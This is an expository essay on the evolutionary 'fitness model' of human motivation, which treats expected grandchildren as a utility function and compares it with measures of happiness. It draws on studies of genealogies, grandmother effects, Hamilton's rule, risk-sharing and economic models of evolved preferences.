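# Expected grandchildren as a model of what humans want, and its mismatch with happiness

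## The claim, and the biology and psychology it uses

The fitness model of human motivation is the claim that a single quantity can describe what people want, namely the number of descendants, usually counted in grandchildren, that they could expect to leave. On this model, people choose as though each possible action had a score equal to the number of grandchildren that kind of action would have brought, on average, in the conditions in which humans evolved. Food, sex, friendship, rank and safety count for as much as they once added to that number. Sex with a condom therefore scores well even though it doesn't lead to children, because sex did lead to them for nearly all of human evolution. Tim Tyler, arguing with critics in an online discussion in 2007, said that within the limits of their abilities and knowledge, most organisms act "as though they are trying to have as many descendants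 as possible".

The model's appeal comes from a short argument about brains. Plants and fungi live without brains, and the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides argue that brains exist only because their computations regulated the body and its activities in ways that promoted reproduction. An animal whose brain steered it towards food, mates and safe places for its young left more offspring than a rival whose brain did this less well, and the offspring inherited the better brain. After enough generations, the remaining brains are those that produced behaviour that left descendants. Most of the disagreement about the model concerns the seemingly small step from there to saying that such brains pursue descendants.

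### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection occurs when inherited differences between organisms affect how many offspring they leave, and it involves no foresight or goal. Small differences compound over generations. If carriers of one gene variant leave 1% more surviving offspring per generation than carriers of its rival, the ratio of the first group to the second grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 100 generations and about 145 in 500.

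Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or gene variant to later generations, relative to its rivals. Because this contribution is expected rather than actual, identical twins with the same prospects have the same fitness, even if lightning kills one in childhood and the other has five children. Some biologists have instead defined fitness by the offspring an organism actually leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under this definition, "survival of the fittest" means only that organisms with more offspring have more offspring.

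The traditional alternative equates fitness with the expected number of offspring, an average over the ways a life might go. The philosophers Pence and Ramsey accept that this formula has counterexamples too, and they propose a different mathematical model of the same underlying tendency to reproduce. The average can mislead because it ignores variation between generations. A line of organisms that leaves exactly two offspring per head in every generation grows fourfold in two generations, while a line that alternates between one and three also averages two but grows only threefold. A model of motivation that counts expected grandchildren has the same weakness. Biologists also use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness.

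An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because of its effect on fitness in past conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* gives mental examples, including the abilities to recognise emotional expressions, tell kin from non-kin and remember where edible plants grow. A trait's ancestral environment is the range of past conditions under which selection favoured it. Evolutionary psychologists call this the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", a notion that *Sense and Nonsense* (2002) traces to John Bowlby's 1969 work. They usually picture it as the Stone Age life of hunter-gatherers. This is a simplification, since a liking for sweet food is surely far older than human hunting.

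A proxy is something that people want for itself and that used to correlate with higher fitness, such as sugar, sex or status. Mismatch occurs when conditions change and a proxy no longer correlates with fitness. The standard example is a strong appetite for sugar, which helped people when calories were scarce but harms them now that sugary food is easy to get.

### Utility and expected utility

The other half of the model comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose. A utility function gives each outcome a number. Agents seldom know which outcome will follow from an action, so the theory uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by its probability. In the theory, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

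Suppose a family of foragers must either stay in a poor valley it knows or cross the hills to an unfamiliar one. Let the utility of each outcome be the number of grandchildren who survive. If the family stays, it has a 90% chance of four grandchildren and a 10% chance of one. If it crosses, it has a 50% chance of seven and a 50% chance of none.

- Staying: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7
- Crossing: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5

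The family stays. If a scout then returns with good news and the chance of success rises to 60%, crossing is worth 4.2. The family should now go because its beliefs have changed, even though its utility function is the same.

Now suppose the family stays even at 4.2 because it dreads ending up with no grandchildren. It may still have a utility function, but one that gives the first few grandchildren more weight than later ones. Some utility function will fit almost any consistent pattern of choice, so saying only that people have one tells us very little. The fitness model is a substantial claim because it specifies which one they have.

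### Three readings of the model

A utility function can describe an agent's choices without appearing anywhere in the agent's head. Three different claims are therefore possible, and the example of a forager climbing a tree for honey can illustrate all of them.

On the **literal reading**, her brain represents descendants as the goal. She climbs because she wants grandchildren and has worked out that honey will help to keep her and her children alive, so she does not need a sweet tooth. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* makes the same point about hunger. An organism that valued reproduction, and knew that starvation would prevent it, would eat without a separate drive to eat, and it would not invent condoms or cookies.

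The **as-if reading** is only the claim that behaviour in ancestral conditions resembles that of an agent with this goal. The forager climbs the tree because she likes sweet things, without thinking of grandchildren, but an agent in her world who did count grandchildren would climb it too. The economist Robin Hanson gives a careful version in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He argues that, to the extent that expected utility theory describes evolved brains at all, their beliefs and values should produce roughly the same behaviour as accurate beliefs combined with a desire for many descendants relative to rivals. He claims this only for the environments in which selection took place. He doesn't think people today hold the goal in so abstract a form; their values, in his account, are a mess of opaque habits and desires. But he does predict, and finds it disturbing, that with enough further evolution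 our descendants will know directly that they value having more descendants, which is close to the literal reading.

On the **historical reading**, which is weaker still, wants exist because they once raised the number of descendants. Suppose a descendant of the forager, many generations later, buys ice cream. Calories no longer limit how many children he can raise, and an agent maximizing expected grandchildren would probably not buy any. He likes ice cream because ancestors with a taste for sweet food left more offspring than those without it. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that present conditions do nothing to explain how organisms are designed. Where organisms do behave adaptively now, other than by chance, they do so because past selection shaped them and the present resembles the past. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations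 of Culture*, called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

Evidence against one reading may not affect the others. The widespread use of contraception counts against the literal reading, since people choose it knowing exactly what it does. It doesn't count against the as-if reading, which makes no prediction about a world with modern contraceptives. To damage the as-if reading, a critic would have to show that people in conditions like the ancestral ones regularly gave up descendants for something else. The historical reading could survive even this, so long as the want had raised fitness on balance. Evidence that a want spread for some other reason, such as imitation or as a side effect of a different trait, would count against the historical reading. The literal reading can also be true where the as-if reading fails, since a man might care only about grandchildren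 but poison his family because of false beliefs about medicine.

The argument about brains supports the historical reading most directly. It also gives fair support to the as-if reading, allowing for the fact that selection is slow and imprecise. It gives little support to the literal reading, because selection acts on a brain through the behaviour that the brain produces. If two foragers climb the same trees, one to have more grandchildren and the other because the food tastes good, neither will leave more offspring than the other.

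### Wanting something and being happy with it

The word "utility" can be confusing because it used to mean pleasure. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two senses. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when the person lives through it, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. The paper's example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very unequal experienced utility.

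People with healthy memories show a milder form of the same gap. Kahneman and colleagues studied colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital, who rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the procedure as a whole. The later judgement correlated with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments (0.67), but almost not at all with the length of the procedure (0.03). In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The added minute was mildly uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came just before it. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the whole procedure more favourably, despite having had more discomfort in total. People's overall memory of an experience is therefore a poor guide to the sum of what they felt during it, and they often base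 their choices on that memory.

The same division applies to surveys of happiness. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), guidance for national statistical offices, distinguishes how people judge their lives, how they feel at particular times, and whether they find what they do meaningful. Decision utility is a fourth thing that a loose use of "happiness" can confuse with these three.

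Researchers infer decision utility from what people choose or how much they would pay, not from asking how happy they are. If a couple try for a third child, their choice is evidence about the decision utility of having one, whatever their mood three years later.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) measures it with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. The instructions to interviewers explain that the question is meant to measure a considered evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state.

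To measure momentary feeling, the OECD recommends a time-use diary in which people list the previous day's activities and answer, for each one, "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" on a scale from −3 to +3. Other researchers send prompts during the day. For one measure in the World Database of Happiness, people receive several text messages a day for 13 days and answer "How happy do you feel?" for that moment, along with two other questions. A cheaper substitute is a question about the day before, such as "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?", which Britain's Office for National Statistics uses. The US National Academies warn that people may ignore prompts at especially good or bad moments, such as a child's first steps or a fight with a spouse. These gaps could make family life look either duller or calmer than it is in studies of parents.

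The last of the four is a sense of meaning. Both statistical bodies ask people to rate, again from 0 to 10, how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile".

A mother who is up at three in the morning with a feverish baby might rate that hour −2, her life as a whole 7, and how worthwhile her activities are 9, and be planning another child. Her ratings and her plan are consistent because each concerns a different thing.

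### The puzzle

If people evolved to want descendants, having another child should count as a success. Yet many parents report being no happier with more children, and some report being less happy. Either the fitness model is wrong about what people want, or it is wrong to infer that people who want something will be happier once they have it.

That inference belongs to psychology, not biology, and its relevance depends on how the model is read. Someone who accepts the literal reading and thinks people are happier when they get what they want should expect parents of four to be more satisfied than similar parents of two. The as-if reading describes only choices, so it implies nothing about feelings. Under the historical reading, people will want things that once led to children, which need not include the children themselves.

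Kahneman and colleagues give a reason to distrust the inference. They describe pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an animal at an important activity, and pain as a "stop" signal. Both signals depend on immediate needs. The pleasure of eating, for example, changes during a meal and normally vanishes or turns into discomfort if the eater continues past fullness. They add that natural selection raises overall fitness but does not necessarily produce organisms that maximize pleasure and minimize pain over time. This makes the parents' reports less surprising but does not explain them. Pleasure draws people to food and sex, which matter to fitness only through the offspring that result. It is still unclear why one more child, the result that matters to fitness, so often brings no more pleasure.

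## What the model counts: children, grandchildren or copies of genes

The fitness model needs a specific quantity as its utility function, and expected grandchildren is only one option. Children are easier to count, while great-grandchildren better reflect the long run over which selection works. A count of gene copies would include those carried by siblings, nieces and cousins as well as descendants. The choice matters because different counts can rank the same two lives in opposite orders.

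### Why grandchildren can be a better count than children

Suppose one couple in a farming village has eight children and another has five. The first couple has less food, land and attention for each child. Fewer of its children reach adulthood, and the survivors have worse prospects and raise smaller families.

| | Larger family | Smaller family |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 8 | 5 |
| Share surviving to adulthood | 60% | 80% |
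| Surviving children | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Children per survivor | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Grandchildren | 9.6 | 10.4 |

The larger family has more births and more surviving children but fewer grandchildren. Biologists call this the quantity-quality trade-off, and in 1947 the ornithologist David Lack applied the idea to the number of eggs in a bird's nest. The number of grandchildren is births times the survival rate times children per survivor, and the last two factors may fall as births rise. Here, going from five births to eight is a 60% increase. Lower survival reduces the gain in surviving children to 20%, and because those survivors have smaller families, the couple has about 8% fewer grandchildren. If the trade-off is this steep, the family size that yields the most grandchildren is smaller than the largest family a couple could have. The example doesn't show whether real parents stop near that size.

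The same reasoning could justify counting great-grandchildren, since grandchildren also differ in their prospects. Counting grandchildren is a compromise because, by the time they are born, it is clear whether the children grew up, found partners and became parents, and the grandparents may still be alive to affect the result.

Ronald Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, in his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, also depends on grandchildren. Every child has one father and one mother, so the men of a generation have as many children in total as the women. Suppose 40 men and 60 women together have 240 children. The average man has six and the average woman four. A couple with six sons in that generation could expect 36 grandchildren, while a couple with six daughters could expect 24. Counting children would not show this difference, because both couples have six.

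When men are scarce, a heritable tendency to have sons will spread until the scarcity, and with it the advantage, disappears. A shortage of women favours daughters in the same way. Strictly speaking, selection equalizes the total resources that parents devote to each sex, so if a son took twice the resources to raise that a daughter did, the stable ratio would be two daughters for each son. Selection for grandchildren can therefore shape a trait without making parents want grandchildren or a balanced population.

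### How well the counts predict later generations

In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (2023), Young, Chesterton and colleagues compared several counts using genealogies from Linthal and Elm, two parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus. For 2,230 people born between the late sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries, they estimated what share of the local gene pool in 1990, about ten generations later, came from each person. The estimates rest on family trees, not DNA, and assume that each parent passes on half of their genes to each child. Lifespan explained 13% of the variation in these shares, number of births 28%, number of children who survived to adulthood 32%, and number of grandchildren 57%.

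Grandchildren therefore predicted about twice as well as births. Young and colleagues point out that part of this advantage is automatic, because grandchildren are a generation closer to the outcome and some of the chance events that affect it have already happened. The difference between counting births and counting surviving children was too small to distinguish from zero, which is surprising in a population where about a quarter of people died by the age of five. The researchers suggest that parents who lost a young child often had another soon afterwards. In these parishes, the number of children who grew up mattered less than whether those children married and had families of their own.

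The trade-off in the table did not appear in the genealogies. If it had been strong, children from large families would each have contributed less to the 1990 population, but they contributed slightly more. Siblings may have helped one another, or richer parents may have had more children and also given each one a better start. Such differences in wealth could hide a real trade-off, because comparing rich couples with poor ones doesn't show what would have happened if a given couple had had three more children.

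Even the number of grandchildren left more than 40% of the variation unexplained. By 1990, 73% of the people whose contributions the researchers estimated had no living descendants in their parish, and many of those lines had ended after at least one grandchild was born. Some of these people must have descendants elsewhere, because the researchers counted emigrants as lost to the local gene pool.

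Studies of other animals also support counting grandchildren, but the figures depend heavily on the population. *The legacy of privilege* reports that among spotted hyenas, whose offspring inherit social advantages, the number of grandoffspring tracked long-term genetic contribution more closely than the number of offspring did, in both sexes. In the bird studies that Young and colleagues use for comparison, the number of offspring explained 37% of the variation in this contribution among song sparrows and 32% among scrub-jays, but at most 4% among house sparrows. The house sparrow population had shrunk sharply between the two measurements, and chance deaths may have erased most of the advantage of having more offspring.

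### Grandmothers

Most female animals reproduce until they die, but women can live for decades after menopause. If the model counts only the children a woman bears, nothing she does in those decades can add to her total. The grandmother hypothesis is that selection favoured long life after menopause because older women who helped their children to reproduce had more grandchildren.

*Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women* (Lahdenpera, Lummaa and Helle, 2004) tested this with records of 537 Finnish and about 2,300 Canadian women from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century farming communities. In both countries, women had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived beyond 50. The proportional gain was much larger in Finland, where the women had 11 grandchildren on average, than in Canada, where they had 38.

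The Finnish records also indicate how the gain came about. Sons and daughters whose mother was still alive started their own families 2.4 years earlier and had shorter gaps between their first few births. Their children were more likely to reach 15. Survival improved by 12% if the grandmother was under 60 when the child was born, but by only 3% if she was older.

Long-lived women may have come from healthier or richer families, which would have had more grandchildren anyway. Lahdenpera and colleagues adjusted for social status and local conditions, and found that women who lived longer had not borne more children themselves. People who lived in the same village as their mother had more children than those who lived over 20 kilometres away. Grandmothers improved children's survival between the ages of two and 15, but not in the first two years, when infants depended on their mother's milk.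 Better family health would probably have improved survival in infancy too. Grandmothers' help therefore probably increased the number of grandchildren, although historical records can't rule out every hidden difference between families.

Later research has narrowed the claim. Chapman, Pettay and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-reproductive Lifespan in Women*, studied 5,815 children in pre-industrial Finland. Having a living maternal grandmother aged between 50 and 75 was associated with about 30% higher odds of surviving from age two to five. Paternal grandmothers brought no such benefit. Infants whose paternal grandmother was alive and over 75 had 37% lower odds of reaching age two than those whose paternal grandmother had died. Paternal grandmothers typically lived in the same household, so a frail one may have competed with the baby for food and care.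 In the 2004 study, by contrast, a living mother helped her sons and daughters about equally.

Evidence from other societies is also mixed. Coall and Hertwig (2010), in *Grandparental investment*, summarize a review by Sear and Mace in which a living maternal grandmother improved child survival in 9 of 13 studies, and a paternal grandmother in 9 of 17. Distance seems to matter. Science News Explores, in *Grandmother can be good for grandkids*, describes a study of historical Quebec families in which daughters had on average half a child fewer for every 100 kilometres between them and their mothers, with no benefit beyond 350 kilometres. But *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* reports that, across cultures, women who share a home with their mother or mother-in-law have fewer children. This correlation doesn't show whether living with the older woman reduces births or whether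 families with fewer children are more likely to take her in.

Menopause itself is harder still to explain. According to Coall and Hertwig, several models found that women would have gained more by having further children than by stopping so they could help their families. A later analysis of two Gambian villages found an advantage in stopping once it included both the danger of late childbirth and the help of maternal grandmothers. A rival view is that menopause is a by-product of women outliving the supply of eggs they were born with. Even then, grandmothers could raise their fitness by helping. Lahdenpera and colleagues claim only that this help could explain why women live long after menopause, which is enough to show why a count of births is incomplete.

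*Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* (Chapman and Lummaa, 2024) found that grandmothers improved child survival less as death rates fell, even though they had more opportunity to help. A modern grandmother may work as hard for her grandchildren as earlier grandmothers did, whether or not she enjoys it, but add little to their chances of survival.

### Hamilton's rule and the relatives a grandchild count misses

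Grandchildren are only one kind of relative that a person can help. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a general rule in 1964. A gene that makes its carriers help a relative will tend to spread if

rB > C

Here C is the reduction in the helper's own reproduction, B is the increase in the relative's, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor. Relatedness is 1/2 for a child or full sibling, 1/4 for a grandchild, niece or nephew, and 1/8 for a first cousin.

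Suppose a woman can help her sister raise three children who would otherwise have died, but will have one fewer child of her own as a result. Selection favours helping, because three children weighted by her relatedness to her sister come to 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gives up. Counting gene copies gives the same answer, since three nieces at 1/4 each come to 0.75, while one child comes to 0.5. A woman who cared only about grandchildren would refuse, because she would lose any that her own child might have had, and her sister's children would not give her more.

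Coall and Hertwig argue that Hamilton's condition probably held for ancestral grandparents. Grandparents were closely related to the children they helped, those past childbearing gave up little chance of having more children themselves, and their help could make a large difference in the dangerous early years. But the same argument applies to aunts and uncles, because a niece or nephew is as closely related as a grandchild. A childless man who keeps his brother's four children alive through a famine has done as much for copies of his genes as a man who saves four grandchildren of the same age, but he scores zero on a count of grandchildren.

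Inclusive fitness corrects this, but it credits a man only with the nieces and nephews who exist or survive because of what he did. It is much harder to measure than a number of descendants, since someone has to estimate what would have happened without his help. Young and colleagues excluded help to relatives outside the direct line of descent from their calculations, so their results don't show how much better an inclusive count would predict.

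Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread. To turn it into a description of what people want, theorists build concern for others into the utility function. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, set out a simple version:

U = own welfare + a × the other person's welfare

The weight a runs from −1, for someone who wants to harm the other person as much as to help herself, to 1, for someone who values the other's welfare as much as her own. With this function, a person will help whenever aB > C. If welfare means number of offspring and a equals relatedness, her choices will follow Hamilton's rule. She would value a gain to her sister half as much as the same gain to herself, and a gain to her niece a quarter as much. She doesn't need to know any genetics to do this, as long as her affection is strongest for her closest kin.

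Fixed weights of this kind are too simple in some respects. A husband and wife are normally unrelated, so a weight equal to relatedness would give a spouse's welfare no value. But spouses raise the same children and share the same grandchildren, so a count of descendants handles this case better than relatedness weights do. Other functions let concern vary with circumstances. One multiplies the two people's welfare together, so a person in need is less willing to give. In another, people care more about partners who care about others.

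Clavien and Chapuisat also discuss a mathematical model by Alger and Weibull (2013), in which neither pure selfishness nor simple altruism is stable if some people care about the common welfare but act on this only among people with similar preferences. Selection might therefore favour concern for others that depends on who a person is with, rather than a fixed weight for each degree of kinship. Clavien and Chapuisat conclude that people can be genuinely altruistic, and that such altruism evolved because its usual targets, such as children, romantic partners and long-term cooperators, contributed to the altruist's own fitness.

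### When the expected number is the wrong average

An average can mislead even when it counts the right things, as it did for the line of organisms that alternated between one and three offspring. Suppose instead that each generation is good or bad with equal probability, and that every member of the lineage leaves three descendants in a good generation and one in a bad one. In the long run about half the generations are good, so the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.73 per generation (the square root of 3), not by its average of two. A rival lineage that always leaves 1.9 descendants per member has a lower average but will almost certainly overtake it eventually.

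After 20 generations, a founder of the steady lineage has about 376,000 descendants. A founder of the variable lineage has about 59,000 if ten generations are good and ten are bad. The variable lineage's expected size is higher, at just over a million, because a few extremely lucky histories pull up the average. But the steady lineage is larger in about three-quarters of possible histories.

This result depends on the whole lineage having the same luck. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare one coin toss that decides everyone's outcome with a separate toss for each individual. With separate tosses, about half of a large lineage will leave one descendant each and half will leave three, so the lineage doubles every generation and outgrows the steady rival. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, so the expected number of descendants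 is also the same. When risk is shared, long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithms of the possible outcomes, which gives bad outcomes much more weight than an ordinary average does.

The foraging family choosing between two valleys faced an extreme version of this problem. After the scout's good news, crossing the hills had the higher average number of grandchildren, but it still carried a 40% chance of none. The higher average is a good guide if the family has many relatives who take similar gambles independently. But if all of them cross together and fail, the lineage ends, and a lineage that repeats such a gamble every generation will eventually die out, however high its average.

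One response is to value descendants relative to what everyone else has. Robson and Robalino describe a 2001 model by Curry in which the most successful type maximizes its own offspring divided by the average number others have. In a famine year, when others have one child each, an extra child adds more to this ratio than in a good year, when others have three. This fits the definition of fitness as a contribution relative to rivals, but it makes a person's utility depend on how her neighbours fare as well as on her own family.

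Some theorists question whether shared risk is worse. Robatto and Szentes (2013) found no difference between shared and individual risk in a model where births and deaths occur continuously at rates that do not depend on age. Robson and Samuelson (2019) replied that the difference usually returns when fertility or mortality varies with age, as it does in humans, who spend many years growing up before they can reproduce. They also found that individual risk is not always better.

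Oprea and Robalino (2024) looked for signs of this aversion in a laboratory game. Participants chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. If it missed the stack, they earned money for every box, and if it hit, they earned nothing. A player who cared only about average earnings would stack 25. People playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. Participants took less risk when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 others, even when their choice had no effect on those earnings. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters hung the participant's stack from the ceiling, so that a shot that was bad for the others tended to be good for the participant.

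The evolutionary theory predicts a difference between these conditions, while standard expected utility theory, in which people care only about their own possible earnings, predicts none. The observed effect was small, about the size of the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women. Caution about money in a laboratory is also only indirect evidence of how people weighed risks to their descendants when a whole band could starve together.

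## Why selection produces many separate wants instead of one wish for descendants

Even if expected grandchildren is the right quantity to count, people want food, warmth and friends for their own sake. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why utility does not consist of offspring alone. They count offspring adjusted for quality, so the question applies equally to grandchildren.

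One explanation is that a person who wanted only offspring would often lack the information needed to have them. Some facts that matter to reproduction show up only over many generations, so no individual could discover them. Wants for particular things, such as food, let people act on these facts without knowing them.

### Two sources of information

In Rayo and Robson's model, a person chooses an action, x. Her fitness, y, depends on x and on the state of the world, σ, which nobody observes directly. The best action depends on two clues to σ. The first, s, reflects features of the world that stayed the same for a very long time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. The second, t, is what the person can see, such as the position and strength of the animal she is hunting.

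Rayo and Robson write that Nature "knows" s, which is shorthand for past selection in favour of tastes that suited s. The model leaves out the generations of trial and error and assumes that they ended with the best available utility function. Selection first fixes a utility function that suits s. The person then observes t and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Finally, σ takes some value, which determines how many offspring she has.

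Two other designs would, in theory, also produce the best action. In the first, people would be born knowing s, combine it with t, and care only about offspring. But no woman is born knowing that her children will do better if her mate's immune system is compatible with hers, or able to tell which men are compatible. Instead, compatible men seem to smell good to her. In the second, a utility function would reward exactly one action for every possible t, which would make a person an automaton with an immense list of instructions. Bodies do work a little like this, since a cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is too hot. But people also draw conclusions about situations that no list could cover.

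That leaves a utility function that depends on s but not on t, with the person's own judgement supplying the rest. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, this one is enough:

U = y + α(x,s)

The y term means the person wants offspring. The α term is a liking or dislike for the action itself, whatever its result, and its shape depends on s. If she has several kinds of action to choose, α is the sum of a separate term for each, so she might have one liking for food and another for warmth. Rayo and Robson also prove that y alone is almost never enough, because a person who wanted only offspring would make the best choices for at most one value of s.

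### A worked example

The following case is an illustration and does not come from the paper. A forager must decide how much food to store for the winter, compared with the usual amount. The ideal amount, σ, follows a standard normal distribution, so it is 0 on average and lies within one unit of 0 about two-thirds of the time. Her fitness is

y = −(x − σ)²

The best possible result is zero, and she loses more the further her store is from the ideal in either direction. The clue s comes from the many winters that shaped her ancestors' tastes, and the clue t is what she sees this autumn. Each clue equals σ plus an independent error, which also follows a standard normal distribution.

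With this fitness function, the best choice is the average value of σ given the evidence. Someone who knew both clues would choose (s + t)/3. A forager who wanted only offspring and saw only t would choose t/2.

Now give her a liking for stored food, α = sx − x²/2. Leaving out a constant, her expected utility is −(x − t/2)² + sx − x²/2. This is highest where its slope is zero:

−2(x − t/2) + s − x = 0

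The solution is x = (s + t)/3. She has seen only t, but she chooses what someone who knew both clues would choose.

Let s = 3 and t = 0. Past winters point to storing far more than usual, while this autumn looks ordinary.

| What the forager wants | Amount stored | Expected fitness judged from t alone | Expected fitness given both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only offspring | 0 | −1/2 | −4/3 |
| Offspring and a full store | 1 | −3/2 | −1/3 |

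The forager who likes a full store gains one unit of fitness, although by her own estimate she gives up offspring for food. Across all possible winters and clues, liking a full store cuts her average loss from 1/2 to 1/3.

This forager would accept fewer expected offspring in exchange for more food, so the literal reading of the fitness model is false for her. The as-if reading still holds exactly, because she behaves like an agent who cares only about offspring and also knows what she could have learned from her ancestors' survival.

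The arrangement works only if she doesn't treat her liking as evidence. If she took her strong urge to hoard as a sign of hard winters, worked out s from it, and then also followed the urge, she would count the same information twice. She would store about 1.67 units, and her expected fitness would be −0.78. The model assumes that she reasons from t alone, which rules this out.

### How strong each want should be

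Apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choice, the α in this example equals −(x − s)²/2, which pulls her towards the amount that past experience favours. Rayo and Robson's own example, in which nothing is known about σ before the clues arrive, shows what determines the strength of the pull:

U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

Here λ is the precision of s divided by the combined precision of both clues, and a clue's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. The pull has the same weight as fitness if the clues are equally precise, nine times the weight if s is nine times as precise as t, and one-ninth the weight if s is one-ninth as precise.

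Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Polar bears frighten hikers more than rivers do. Each river is less dangerous than a bear, but hikers meet so many rivers that the total danger from them is greater. According to the model, an inherited fear of large animals with fangs and claws could safely override a person's own judgement because there was seldom a good reason to approach one. There are often good reasons to cross a river, and whether to cross a particular one depends on what the hiker can see.

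The same reasoning can explain a wish to do what others do. Suppose a follower sees what a leader chose but not what the leader knew. The leader's choice contains information, so the follower's best utility function penalizes departing from it. If s and each person's private clue are equally precise, the follower gives two-thirds of the weight to the leader's choice and one-third to her own clue. If s is nine times as precise, the leader's choice gets 10/11 of the weight. Rayo and Robson connect this with a 1989 experiment by Cook and Mineka, in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey but were much harder to teach to fear flowers.

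These cases fit the theory, but people already knew about them. Without an independent measure of how precise s is for bears or flowers, the theory could explain the opposite pattern almost as easily. The proof also assumes that doing more of one thing never makes another less worthwhile. Eating a large meal makes the next hunt less worthwhile, so the theorem doesn't cover every choice a forager faces.

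### Too few births to learn from

A person who cared only about offspring might struggle to learn which habits lead to more children. Arthur Robson gave a reason in a 2001 paper, whose model Samuelson and Swinkels summarize in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). In the model, people must learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. If they value only descendants, they have too few results to learn from. Valuing intermediate goals, such as particular nutrients, reduces the problem.

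In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. A person who doesn't know the probabilities tries each option once, then sticks with whichever brought more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie. She ends up with the worse option a third of the time. People with an inborn preference for A always choose the better option, and they have 1.67 offspring on average, compared with 1.56 for those who experiment. If the two types start out equally common, the type with the preference is about twice as common as the other after ten generations.

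Realistic differences are much harder to detect. Suppose one diet leads to 2.0 surviving children on average and another to 2.2, with a variance of 4 in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, someone would have to compare about 1,570 completed lives on each diet. A band of 100 people might include 50 adults, so it would take more than 60 generations to supply enough lives for both groups, even if somebody kept records.

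Selection works without anyone keeping records. In a large population, the 10% advantage would compound over generations, so a gene variant that made people prefer the better diet would spread even though no one in any generation could have noticed the difference.

Robson and Robalino explain why people inherit likings for foods rather than fixed instructions for finding them. A food's contribution to fitness may stay the same for thousands of generations, while the best place to find it changes with the season. Inherited instructions about places would go out of date, but a forager who likes the food can learn where it is from a few days of searching. Wants of this kind concern things that matter reliably enough for selection to act on, and that turn up often enough for a person to learn how to get them.

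### Errors in judgement and the biases that correct them

Rayo and Robson's forager reasons perfectly from what she sees, and her tastes supply all the information she lacks. Samuelson and Swinkels consider people who both lack information and reason imperfectly. In their model, a person accepts or rejects an option, such as eating food that is risky to obtain. Accepting and rejecting each have their own chance of success, which means surviving long enough to reproduce. She gets a noisy signal of each chance and must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, even though some signals are more reliable than others. Selection can also give her a bonus for accepting, which she enjoys whether or not she succeeds.

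If her estimates are right on average in the cases where she is undecided, the best bonus is zero. A person who fully understood the causes and probabilities in her world would therefore do best with a utility function that counted only descendants. For anyone else, some bonus or penalty almost always raises fitness, which on this account is why people have appetites.

One of the paper's examples can be retold as a story about food. A woman knows exactly how likely she is to survive if she eats, and this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she goes hungry, her chance is always one in three, but her impression of it is pure noise. If she places no value on eating itself, she survives 50% of the time. The best appetite for her survival makes eating worth a third as much to her as surviving, and raises her survival rate to about 52.5%. If she knew the true odds, she would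 survive 55.6% of the time, so the appetite makes up for less than half of the survival she loses through ignorance.

The size of the bonus depends on the mistakes people make when they are close to indifferent, not on how important the action is. Courtship matters greatly to reproduction, but a person who enjoys sex and knows how courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courting. Blinking is partly under conscious control, but nobody can go without it for more than a few seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because people are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

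Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust wants more easily than it can improve beliefs. Random mutations can easily make someone like carrots a little more, and selection will favour the change if it works, however complicated the reason. Building knowledge of vitamin A and its effects into a brain would take far more coordinated changes. Mutations can likewise adjust the strength of sexual desire much more easily than they can build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth.

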